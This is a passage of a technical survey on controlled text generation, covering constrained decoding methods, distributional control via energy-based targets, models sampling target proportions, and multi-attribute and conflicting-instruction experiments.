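Constrained beam search prevents this by making texts compete only with others that have met the same requirements. In *Guided Open Vocabulary Image Captioning with Constrained Beam Search*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) developed the method to describe photographs. In their example, a caption must contain "chair" or "chairs", and also "desk" or "table". A finite automaton needs four states to record which of these requirements a caption has met, and the program keeps a separate beam for each state.

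| State | Chair word used? | Table word used? | A caption the beam might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | A cat asleep on |
| 1 | Yes | No | A cat on a chair |
| 2 | No | Yes | A table with a cat |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | A cat on a chair by a table |

If b is 2 and the leading candidates after two words are "A cat" (probability 0.20), "A dog" (0.15), "A chair" (0.01) and "A table" (0.008), ordinary beam search keeps only "A cat" and "A dog". Constrained beam search keeps all four, because "A chair" has moved to state 1 and "A table" to state 2, where there are no other candidates yet. A few words later, "A cat on a chair" also reaches state 1 and will probably displace the weaker caption there. The search can end only with a finished caption from state 3.

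Alternative forms of a word add no states, since "chairs" moves a caption to the same state as "chair". Each extra keyword, however, doubles the number of states. With k keywords there are 2^k states, each with its own beam, so four keywords need 16 beams and ten need 1,024. At five captions per beam, ten keywords would mean extending 5,120 captions at every step. Anderson and colleagues needed at most four keywords, which was manageable.

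### Grouping by count and by logic

Grid beam search (Hokamp and Liu, 2017) groups texts by how many requirements they have met instead of which ones, so ten keywords need 11 groups instead of 1,024. Post and Vilar's *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) divides a single beam among those groups, so the size of the beam no longer depends on the number of keywords.

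The drawback of this saving is that a text with the two easiest required words counts the same as one with the two hardest. The first is usually more probable, so the search ends up keeping mostly texts that still lack the difficult words.

*NeuroLogic Decoding* (Lu, West and colleagues, 2020) groups texts by which requirements they have permanently met, but holds only a limited number of texts in total. It accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not". A recipe might have to satisfy

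(beef or steak) and (garlic) and (not pork)

At each step, the program discards texts that have irreversibly broken a ban, are too improbable, or have met too few requirements. It then groups the rest and takes the best text from each group in turn until the beam is full. A text that ends partway through a required phrase gets a small bonus, for example at "soy" when the recipe must mention "soy sauce".

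Lu and colleagues compared the methods on CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model is given a few everyday concepts and must use them all, in any inflection, in one sentence. They used a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. BLEU-4 measures overlap with sentences that people wrote for the same concepts.

| Method | Concepts included | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 82.2% | 24.7 |
| Grid beam search | 97.2% | 16.8 |
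| Dynamic beam allocation | 97.4% | 18.6 |
| NeuroLogic | 97.7% | 26.7 |

All three constrained methods included nearly every concept, but only NeuroLogic did so without making the sentences less like human ones. The two older methods can't accept alternatives for a required word, and forcing one exact form into the sentence probably causes some of their drop in similarity to human sentences.

Bans and requirements also work together. In recipe generation, NeuroLogic raised the share of listed ingredients mentioned from 86.5% to 95.8% and cut the number of unlisted ingredients from 14.3% to 0.6% of the number listed. In translation into German, requiring the correct gender of a job title and forbidding the other raised accuracy from 60.5% to 91.0%.

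### Building a sentence around the keywords

*Parallel Refinements for Lexically Constrained Text Generation with BART* (He, 2021) introduces C-BART, which uses the list of keywords as its first draft. An encoder labels each token in the draft "copy", "replace" or "insert before". A decoder then makes all the replacements and insertions at once, and the result becomes the next draft. The process stops when a round changes nothing.

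The first round turned the keywords "lovely", "time", "forever" and "try" into "this lovely experience time and forever to try". The second added "was", "it" and a few other tokens. The third added "first" and "here" around "time" and put "took" before "forever", which made the draft a readable, favourable review of a first visit.

C-BART never lets its decoder replace a keyword, so every keyword survives. In the 2026 comparison by Lorandi and Belz, it was the only method that included all the keywords in nearly every text. C-BART also can't reorder the keywords, because none of its three actions changes the order of the words. The decoder fills each gap independently of the others and so tends to repeat itself, which is why the program has to penalise words that are already in the draft.

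### Estimating whether the words will still appear

Masking, which blocks only the tokens that would make a requirement impossible to meet, is a poor way to require a word when used alone. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence must end with "in the park". With masking alone, the model wrote about a suspect's silhouette and something "heavily secured", then the program stuck the phrase on the end. The paper's own system, Ctrl-G, wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

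The mask can also fail outright, because a text can reach its length limit without the keyword, just as a JSON record can be cut off before its closing bracket. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter mask that allows only tokens that leave enough room to fit the keyword in. This guarantees the keyword, but the mask still doesn't distinguish openings that lead naturally to the keyword from those where it has little chance of fitting.

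Ctrl-G replaces the yes-or-no mask with a probability. It multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the estimated chance that the finished text will contain all the required words. The estimate comes from an automaton like the one in the table of captions and a hidden Markov model, the kind of simple stand-in that Weng and colleagues used for toxicity. Working backwards from the last position, Ctrl-G calculates the chance of ending in the accepting state from every combination of automaton state, hidden state and number of tokens left.

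Take the chair and the table again, with a stand-in so simple that it writes each word with probability 0.05 at every position. If the caption has used neither word and has ten positions left, the chance that both will appear is

1 − 2 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.90¹⁰ = 0.15

If the caption already contains "chair", only "table" is missing, and the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Writing "chair" now therefore makes success about 2.7 times as likely as writing an unrelated word, and Ctrl-G favours it by that factor. The factor grows as fewer positions remain. With two positions left after the current one, the chance is 0.0975 if "chair" is written now and 0.005 if an unrelated word is, a factor of 19.5. With one left, if the caption has neither word, the current word must be one of them. A real hidden Markov model also takes some context into account, so "chair" gets a larger boost after "sat on a" than after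 "yesterday".

This stand-in has to be trained only once, on millions of samples from the base model, and then works for any requirement that an automaton can express. The time per token grows in proportion to the size of the automaton, so it again doubles with each keyword. This doubling doesn't occur if the words must come in a fixed order, because the automata then join end to end and their sizes add instead of multiplying. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) reuses the system in reinforcement learning to make a model try out reasoning that contains chosen phrases.

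Zhang, Kung and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate passages that had to include one to three given phrases. The workers didn't know about the requirement and judged only the writing, from 1 to 5. Ctrl-G ran on a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Task and system | Phrases included | Quality | Phrases included and quality above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story, GPT-4 | 56% | 4.44 | 56% |
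| Continuing a story, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.98 | 89% |
| Filling a gap, GPT-4 | 60% | 3.33 | 41% |
| Filling a gap, Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.56 | 76% |

When continuing a story, Ctrl-G scored 4.13 without required phrases, only 0.15 points higher than with them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones would surely include more of the required phrases when given only a prompt.

### What a ban does to the rest of the answer

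*One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, April 2026) found that banning a comma or a common word can make a model's answers less thorough, even though English offers plenty of ways to avoid either. Seven instruction-tuned models answered 40 questions that call for a detailed answer, with and without one of eight bans in the prompt. A judge model compared both answers side by side and rated how thoroughly each covered its subject. The ratings fell by an average of 14% to 48%, depending on the model and the judge. The table gives some of the losses for three of the models, all from the same judge.

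| Ban | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 27.0% | 60.9% | 19.0% |
| The word "the" | 22.6% | 42.1% | 18.8% |
| All eight bans, average | 23.4% | 39.9% | 14.2% |

The shorter answers lost content. On a sample of the questions, they kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the unrestricted answers, and ten human evaluators reported losses similar to the judge's. The loss is easy to miss when the judge evaluates answers one at a time, which showed a drop of only 3.5% for Llama.

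The models did better when they first answered freely and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the". Llama kept 96% of the original length and Mistral 91%, though Qwen kept only 59%. Before instruction tuning, the same models showed no consistent loss. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that the ban makes a tuned model plan a shorter answer from the start, and they could predict much of the variation in length from the model's activations before it generated any text. If they are right, a mask that the prompt never mentions might avoid the problem, but they tested only bans in prompts.

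In the Taboo study, people guessed the target word from a model's description 38.10% of the time when a mask or backtracking enforced the ban and 23.44% of the time when the prompt did. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a prompted model becomes overcautious and vague, while a mask pushes it towards a precise paraphrase. Descriptions that leaked the target may account for part of the difference. All the models did far worse than people, whose descriptions led others to the right word at least 85% of the time.

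The third method, feature steering, pushed the model's activations away from sparse autoencoder features linked to the forbidden words. It scored 31.03% with the guessers but followed the rules on only 55.7% of cards. English, French or Spanish also appeared in 44.83% of the steered Italian descriptions (13 of 29), compared with 6.35% (4 of 63) under the mask or backtracking and none with a prompt. The samples are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is too large to be chance. Switching languages is a problem for a ban because a foreign word passes a check for Italian stems.

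### Present but misused

Requiring a word can improve a text when the word gives the model information it lacks. When Anderson and colleagues required captions to include the correct label for the main object in each photograph, the share that people rated at least as good as a human's rose from 11% to 22%. But a model can include a required word and still use it badly. For a photograph of people playing tennis, a model required to use "pink", "tennis", "crowd" and "ball" described a crowd standing around a pink tennis ball. In the story test, Ctrl-G included the required phrases in every gap it filled, but 24% of the filled passages still fell short on quality.

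Keywords can also be numbers in a calculation. Zhang, Kung and colleagues took 293 school maths problems on which a model had left out some of the given numbers, and used Ctrl-G to encourage the model to include them in its reasoning. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points, but only to 28.3%.

Translators face this problem whenever a client supplies a glossary. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) notes that a decoder that forces the exact glossary form into a translation may make the sentence ungrammatical, because in many languages a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence. In *GLOSS-MT* (2026), training examples instead mark only the dictionary form of each term, and the model learns to inflect it. Putting the glossary in the prompt is simpler. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) found that this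 made every system match the preferred terms more often, but also suppressed the acceptable variation in wording that is typical of human translators. The Cohere translation report *North Small Translate* (2026) points out that a model that blindly copied every glossary entry into its output would score well on the report's terminology data.

*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (Wu, Court and Elsner, November 2026) tested whether nine models would follow a wrong glossary when translating Mandarin into English. The glossary gave new meanings to 150 familiar nouns, such as "apple" for the word that means "programmer". The models used the new meaning in 75.07% of responses when it was in a different category from the original, and in 79.58% when it was in the same category, as when one fruit replaced another.

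Even when the sentence clearly suited the usual meaning, as a sentence about employment suits "programmer", the models wrote the supplied word 64.29% of the time. They did so slightly less often for common words than for rare ones. Changing "means" to "may mean" in the prompt lowered overall use of the supplied word from 75.07% to 57.34%, while repeating the definition up to five times in the same place had little effect.

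Seven of the nine models used the new meaning more often than not, even when instructed to ignore it. Reasoning cut GPT-5.5's rate under that instruction from 29.08% to zero, but it made two Qwen models adopt the new meaning almost every time. Larger models also adopted it more often than smaller ones from the same family. A test that checked only for the supplied word would have counted these higher rates as better control. Wu, Court and Elsner therefore recommend leaving unsuitable entries out of the prompt and checking translations for unwanted meanings as well as requested ones.

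## Proportions across many texts: distributional control

A publisher who wants half of a model's biographies to be about women has to check a sample, because a single biography of a woman could also come from a model that writes about women 7% of the time. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. A model with a true share of 50% will write between 40 and 60 biographies of women in about 96% of batches of 100.

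Rewarding texts one at a time doesn't produce the right share either. Suppose each biography of a woman earns a reward of r₁ and every other biography earns r₀. If s is the share about women, the average reward is

s · r₁ + (1 − s) · r₀

which is a straight line in s. It peaks at all women or at none, and if the two rewards are equal, every share does equally well. No choice of r₁ and r₀ makes 50% the single best share.

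### Constraints as averages

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) describes each requirement with a feature φ(x), a number that a program computes from a text x. For the biographies, φ(x) is 1 if the subject is a woman and 0 otherwise. The user sets a target for the feature's expectation, which is its average over everything the model writes.

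A target of 0.5 is a distributional constraint, while a target of 1 is pointwise, because a feature that never exceeds 1 can average 1 only if every text scores 1. A request can combine the two, such as by requiring every biography to be about an athlete and half to be about women.

Classifier scores can also serve as features, but their average is less informative. An average positivity of 0.5 could mean that half the texts are glowing and half are scathing, or that every text is lukewarm.

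### The closest distribution that meets the targets

Many distributions put the share of women at 50%. A model that only ever wrote one biography of Marie Curie and one of Isaac Newton, equally often, would do it. Khalifa and colleagues choose the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, to keep as much of its fluency and variety as possible. They write a(x) for the base model's probability of a text (so a no longer stands for the attribute) and p(x) for the target. The solution is

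p(x) = a(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)) / Z

where λ · φ(x) is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own weight λ, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A short argument shows why nothing else is closer. Let c be any distribution that meets the same targets. The log ratio of p to a is λ · φ(x) − log Z, which depends on a text only through its features. Since c and p have the same average features, this log ratio has the same average under both. Its average under p is KL(p‖a), and its average under c is KL(c‖a) − KL(c‖p). Therefore

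KL(c‖a) = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖a)

and because KL(c‖p) is positive unless c and p are identical, c is always further from the base model than p is.

A pointwise constraint would need an infinite λ. If all the constraints are pointwise, the solution is the base model with every failing text filtered out, which is the same target as exact conditioning on a yes-or-no attribute. When a request mixes pointwise and distributional constraints, a large finite λ comes close enough.

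### From 7.4% to 50%

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies the resulting model generated were about women, compared with 18.6% of those on English Wikipedia. Top-p sampling, which drops unlikely tokens, may have contributed to the gap.

The target multiplies the probability of each biography of a woman by e^λ before rescaling, so the new share is

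0.074e^λ / (0.074e^λ + 0.926)

This equals 50% when e^λ is 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, which gives λ ≈ 2.53. After division by Z, here 1.85, each biography of a woman is 6.8 times as likely as before and every other biography is 0.54 times as likely. Proportions within each group stay the same. If the base model produces about twice as many biographies of actresses as of women scientists, that ratio is the same in the target distribution.

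The KL divergence from the base model is 0.5 · log 6.76 + 0.5 · log 0.54, or about 0.65 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Making every biography about a woman would raise the divergence to 2.60 nats.

This simple formula doesn't work for several overlapping features, so Khalifa and colleagues estimate λ by importance sampling. They draw 20,000 texts from the base model, give each a weight of exp(λ · φ(x)), and calculate the weighted average of each feature. In the gender example, the sample would contain about 1,480 biographies of women and 18,520 others. At λ = 2.53, each biography of a woman counts 12.5 times as much as each of the others, so the two groups carry equal weight. A program adjusts λ until the weighted averages are close to the targets, using the same 20,000 texts for every value it tries.

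### Turning a score into a model that writes

The product a(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)), before division by Z, is an energy-based model, which assigns a score to a whole text. These scores can be used to compare two finished biographies, but they don't provide the next-token probabilities needed to generate one.

Rejection sampling would work for the gender example. A program would generate biographies with the base model and keep all those about women and a random 8% of the others. The biographies it keeps would follow p exactly, and each would take about 6.8 attempts on average. Rarer attributes require many more attempts. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a test of sampling methods for behaviours as rare as one response in 100,000, and used a billion labelled responses to obtain exact samples for comparison. They describe sampling that uses little compute and stays close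 to the exact distribution as an open problem.

Khalifa and colleagues instead train a copy of the base model, written π, to imitate p. Ordinary training would need samples from p, which they don't have, so they sample from another model q, at first the base model, and multiply each text's training step by a(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)) / q(x). At the start, this multiplier is 12.5 for a biography of a woman and 1 for any other. Whenever π gets closer to p than q is, they replace q with the current π. Replacing q speeds up training most when the feature is rare, because the base model generates few examples of it.

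### What the training achieved

The share of women rose to 36.7% according to the results table, or 35.6% according to the main text. The other experiments either set four profession targets at once or required a single profession and set a target of 50% women among the subjects.

| Request | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions: art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
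| Four professions: science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Four professions: business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Four professions: sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Only sports / half women | 100% / 50% | 17.5% / 7.4% | 92.9% / 31.9% |
| Only art / half women | 100% / 50% | 11.4% / 7.4% | 88.6% / 36.6% |
| Only business and politics / half women | 100% / 50% | 10.1% / 7.4% | 82.4% / 37.7% |
| Only science / half women | 100% / 50% | 1.2% / 7.4% | 74.7% / 28.8% |

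Every share moved toward its target, and the two with targets of 10% nearly reached them. The increases were too small, most of all for science, the rarest profession.

The features behind these numbers are crude. A program classifies the subject as a woman or not by the proportion of female pronouns, and identifies professions from word lists. "Player" counts as sports, so a chess or piano player would be counted there. The four profession targets also add up to 100%, while the base model's four shares add up to only about 43%. Unless many biographies matched two lists, nearly every biography had to contain a listed word, which made the targets harder to meet than they look.

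The gender experiment has no reinforcement-learning baseline, because a standard reward applies to one text at a time. Khalifa and colleagues instead compared their method with reinforcement learning on 17 pointwise constraints. When they rewarded "very positive" text, plain reinforcement learning produced phrases such as "highest quality performance performance performance". A model trained to maximise the energy-based score produced the same sentence, thanking readers for supporting journalism, in all 10,000 samples. Ziegler and colleagues' existing method, which adds a KL penalty, did only somewhat better, with two sentences making up 7,978 of 10,000 samples. Across the 17 tests, it met the constraints slightly more often than distribution matching but produced less varied text.

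### Why the share stopped at 37%

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difficulty to training π rather than to defining p. To examine it, they generated a million texts with GPT-2, kept the 4,600 that contained the word "amazing", and fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of them. Although these were exact samples from the filtered target, the model predicted the held-back texts best when only 56% of its own output contained the word. Further training raised the percentage but worsened its predictions, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. Better sample weighting alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap, though more examples might have helped.

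The training objective also only weakly penalises the remaining shortfall. Suppose 36.7% of the texts π generates are about women and π otherwise matches the target. The divergence that training minimises, KL(p‖π), is then 0.037 nats, down from 0.65 at the start. That is a 94% reduction, although the share of texts about women is still 13 points too low.

Part of the shortfall may come from the target itself. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ once the squared error was below 0.01, so with a single constraint, a fitted share of just over 40% would pass.

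*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) generalised the training method to a family of distance measures. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically, often beat KL(p‖π) by a wide margin, but no measure was best for every purpose.

### The target hidden in a KL penalty

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that users don't freely choose the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty matches. That distribution is proportional to a(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 otherwise, this is Khalifa and colleagues' formula with λ = 1/β. The average reward changes linearly with the share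 of biographies about women, but subtracting the penalty gives a curve that can peak at a share between 0 and 1.

The share at the peak depends on β in a way that is hard to guess. When the base model writes about women 7.4% of the time, the share rises to 18% with β = 1, about 50% with β = 0.4 and 99.9% with β = 0.1. It also depends on the base model's starting share. If that were 20%, β = 0.4 would lead to about 75%.

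Korbak and colleagues therefore object that β has no clear meaning, whereas a distributional constraint specifies the share directly. A developer can work backwards from 50% to the right β, but that is the same calculation as finding λ. In a later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) calls this kind of reinforcement learning a special case of distribution matching, which is "strictly more general". The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because any target that gives every text some probability can be written as a reward, β · log(p(x)/a(x)), although the developer must work out the target first.

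The connection also yielded a better training method. Khalifa and colleagues' multipliers are always positive, so training makes every sampled text more likely. Only the differences between multipliers move the model towards the target, which makes training noisy. Korbak and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, a technique from reinforcement learning. At the start of training, the baseline equals Z. In the gender example, the multipliers of 12.5 and 1 become about 10.7 and −0.85, so training directly discourages the over-represented group. With their method and batches of 256 texts, half of the model's output contained the word "amazing" after a million samples. The original method never reached that level with batches of that size.

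### Asking a chat model for a proportion

A user of a chat model can state the desired proportion in the prompt. But each call is separate, and the model has no access to its outputs from the others. To match the proportion, it has to give each option the correct probability in every call.

Post-trained models are bad at matching a target distribution across many calls. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature can't fix this, because the model sometimes favored one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2. But when asked to describe the distribution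 in a single call, the model was almost exactly right.

The problem grows during post-training. Jang and colleagues measured total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 before post-training and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three successive stages. Extra training on code, without instructions, did not cause a similar increase in another model.

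*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) changes post-training by using a collection of more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, such as survey responses, poems and random draws. Each training example is a description of the task followed by several answers in random order, and the model learns to predict only the answers. It has only the description to go on when predicting the first answer, so it does best by spreading probability over all the answers that fit. When predicting later answers, it learns to adjust to the ones it has already seen. Training stops after one pass through the data, because memorising particular answers would undo the effect.

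They tested three models on seven new sets of questions, each question having at most seven possible answers, and compared the model's probabilities with the target using Jensen–Shannon divergence. Spectrum Tuning beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and lost in one. Ordinary instruction tuning made the match worse in 20 of the 21 according to the results table, or in all 21 according to the text. When Gemma 3 12B was asked to draw a ball from an urn with stated proportions of colours, the divergence was 0.071 for the pretrained model, 0.185 after instruction tuning and 0.021 after Spectrum Tuning. Models trained with Spectrum Tuning were generally worse than instruction-tuned ones at tasks with one right answer, and often ignored requests such as "in five words".

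Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, repair a model that already has instruction tuning. They use a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Giving every response the same score for how well the group matches the target has no effect, since subtracting the average leaves zero. Their reward instead depends on the individual outcome:

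2 × (target share of this outcome − its share among the other responses)

Suppose 5 biographies in a group of 64 are about women and the target is 50%. Each of the five gets a reward of 2 × (0.5 − 4/63), or about 0.87, and each of the other 59 gets about −0.84. As the group approaches the target, the rewards shrink towards zero.

Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. On survey answers and urn draws, training removed 80% to 92% of the error beyond normal sampling variation. Arabi and colleagues worked with lists of possible outcomes and left free-form text as the next step.

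In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to draw numbers from mathematical distributions such as the Gaussian. The training carried over to some open-ended requests, and the models gave more varied answers when asked for a random city or animal. However, some of the models became worse at arithmetic.

### Drawing the attribute first

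Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, ran the closest recent counterpart to the biography experiment, covering 39 occupations in Britain and America. They asked models 100 times per occupation for a person's gender, among other attributes. Stating the target in the prompt increased the average error for all four models. Their method trains the model to begin with a special token that stands for one gender, then write a response that agrees with it. The random choice then happens at that single token, whose probabilities are easy to train.

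The table shows how far the share of each gender was from an even split, on average, for British occupations and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Average error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| No stated target | 30.8 |
| Target stated in the prompt | 33.1 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced examples | 8.0 |
| Special token | 4.6 |

An error of 50 points means that the model always chose the same gender for a given occupation. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and tends to settle on one best response. The special token's error is close to the minimum, since even a perfect sampler would miss the target by about four points on average when drawing 100 responses.

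In stories about a day in someone's working life, the method failed to control gender. When the target was an even split, it changed the average error by at most one point for any of the four models, though it reduced the error for sentiment by 10 to 17 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. If so, the model may be drawing the right token and then writing a story that doesn't match it.

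A program can also make the draw itself by randomly adding "about a woman" or "about a man" to each prompt, which turns one distributional constraint into a series of pointwise ones. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) uses this approach to set gender shares of 50/50 or 75/25 in biographies by fine-tuned Llama 3.2 models. The method needs no λ, and the shares will be right if the model follows each request. But unlike Khalifa and colleagues' target, it doesn't keep the biographies within each group as the base model would have written them. It also requires a list of options, and Baldelli and colleagues point out that some requests have valid answers nobody can list in advance.

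## Several attributes at once

A model that meets each of ten independent requirements 95% of the time meets all ten only about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. To meet all ten 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

Real requirements are rarely independent, so their individual success rates don't determine how often a text meets all of them. If each of ten requirements is met in 95% of texts, the joint success rate could be anywhere from 50%, when no text fails more than one requirement, to 95%, when all the failures fall on the same texts.

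Dependence between attributes also affects how far control must move the base model. Suppose 10% of the model's texts are funny and 10% are formal. If the two attributes are independent, one text in 100 is both, and conditioning exactly on both gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base model. If funny texts are usually informal and only one text in 1,000 is both, the divergence is 6.9 nats.

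### Adding scores over whole texts

The most direct way to combine attributes is to multiply the base model's probability by a score for each one, which is the same as adding logarithms. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, do this with an energy-based model. Each part of the request has an energy, which is low when the text does well, and the total is a weighted sum:

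E(x) = α₁E₁(x) + α₂E₂(x) + … + αₖEₖ(x)

The probability of a text x is proportional to e^(−E(x)), where the energy E(x) combines a fluency term with attribute terms. The fluency term comes from BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the words on both sides. An attribute term can be −log p(a|x) from a classifier, a count of words from a list, or the distance from a text that the user wants to revise. Each term only has to score complete texts, so a user can add an existing classifier without the retraining on fragments that FUDGE would require.

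To generate text, the program starts with the prompt and a row of blanks, or with the text to be revised, and changes one word at a time. It hides a word at random, draws a replacement from BERT's probabilities, and accepts the new text x′ with probability

min(1, e^(E(x) − E(x′)) · b(old word) / b(new word))

where b is the probability that BERT gives each word in that position. Otherwise the old word stays. Without the ratio of b values, words that BERT suggests often would appear too often in the final text.

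Suppose the draft is "The waiter was awesome", the user wants a positive and formal sentence, and the program draws "courteous" as a replacement. All the weights are 1 in this example.

| Word | Fluency energy | Positivity score | Formality score | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awesome | 10.0 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 11.66 |
| courteous | 10.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 10.83 |

The new word is slightly worse on fluency and positivity but much better on formality, so the energy falls by 0.83 and the first factor is 2.3. If BERT gives "courteous" a probability of 0.06 and "awesome" 0.02, the second factor is one third, and the program accepts the change 77% of the time. With twice the weight on formality, the program would always accept it.

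When attributes conflict, their weights determine which one is satisfied less well. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested two weightings when reversing the sentiment of Yelp reviews. With more weight on the sentiment classifier, 90.0% of sentences had the right sentiment and 2.84 tokens changed per sentence. With more weight on staying close to the original, 82.9% had the right sentiment and 1.83 tokens changed.

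Another experiment rewrote sentences to change how much control a character seems to have over events, for example by replacing "wished" with "pursued". When only a classifier guided the rewriting, 96.5% of sentences passed the classifier, but only 69.0% passed a check against a list of verbs. With only the verb list, 86.0% passed the verb check and 23.1% passed the classifier. With both, about 90% passed each test, but overlap with the original sentences was 39.8, down from 56.3 with the classifier alone.

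### Using gradients to change every word

Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, use the same kind of weighted sum but search for good texts differently. COLD replaces each word with a list of scores for every word in the vocabulary. These scores can change smoothly, so the energy has a gradient, and each step adjusts all positions at once:

y ← y − η∇E(y) + random noise

where y is the table of scores and η is the step size. The noise shrinks over 2,000 steps, so the program explores widely at first and settles down later. At the end, it chooses a word for each position, mostly from those the base model considers likely.

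Changing several words at once helps when a better text is several edits away and each edit alone would make the text worse. Qin and colleagues tested this by changing the start of a story and asking for a new ending that stayed close to the old one. Mix and Match tended to get stuck near the original ending. COLD explored further, but every score it uses must have a gradient, so it can't use a plain verb count without a smooth substitute.

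Both methods are slow because they rescore the text many times. For 20 tokens, Mix and Match tries up to 300 replacements, and it calculates the fluency energy by hiding each position in turn. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that it takes 8 seconds per text of this length, compared with 0.4 for FUDGE. On the story endings, Mix and Match took 33.5 seconds per sample, and COLD took 22.7 with a model of similar size.

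Adding more scores can also make the writing worse. When COLD wrote the missing middle sentence of a story, people rated its grammar 4.17 out of 5 and its overall coherence 2.83. Removing the score that encouraged keywords from the story's ending raised grammar to 4.54 but lowered coherence to 2.69.

### Requests that conflict

Combined control can fail because the attributes conflict, the training data ties them together, or the model fails to follow a long list of instructions. The clearest conflicts are logical. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, tested all 231 pairs of 22 checkable instructions and found 15 that no text could satisfy, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. JSON was the main source of conflict. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to write JSON, which broke four others, including requests for a Markdown heading and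 a closing summary line.

About 12% of the other 216 pairs also failed significantly more often than their separate success rates predicted. That figure is uncertain, since the paper's confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%. Some instructions helped each other. For example, the model could meet a request for named sources more easily when it also had to include a section where they could go.

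Longer lists of instructions contain more conflicts because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of instructions. A random list of five contains an average of 0.65 pairs that cannot both be followed, and a list of twenty contains 12.3. When Anand and Chattaraj lengthened random lists from one instruction to twenty, the share of instructions followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

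Much of this drop was unavoidable. About nine in ten lists of twenty instructions include the JSON instruction, and following it means breaking at least seven others, while ignoring it breaks only that one. Part of the gap between the models could therefore come from which of the conflicting instructions each one followed. Rewriting the list with notes on which instruction takes priority raised GPT-5-mini's score by an average of 11 percentage points across lists of 8 to 20 instructions, but made no reliable difference to Claude's.

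Conflicts of style are harder to identify, because a text can be both funny and persuasive even if each joke risks weakening the argument. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write at five levels of one attribute, with and without also requesting a level of a second. They chose pairs of attributes that should be separately adjustable. GPT-4.1 compared the outputs two at a time to rank them. They then measured control as the correlation between this ranking and the requested levels, where 1 is perfect control and 0 is none.

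The table averages results over arguments, stories and descriptions of structured data. The first number is for the attribute alone, and the second is for the attribute with its partner set to a random level.

| Attribute (partner) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.77 → 0.35 | 0.95 → 0.79 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.83 → 0.54 | 0.98 → 0.75 | 0.96 → 0.82 |
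| Clarity (politeness) | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.53 → 0.07 | 0.73 → 0.55 |
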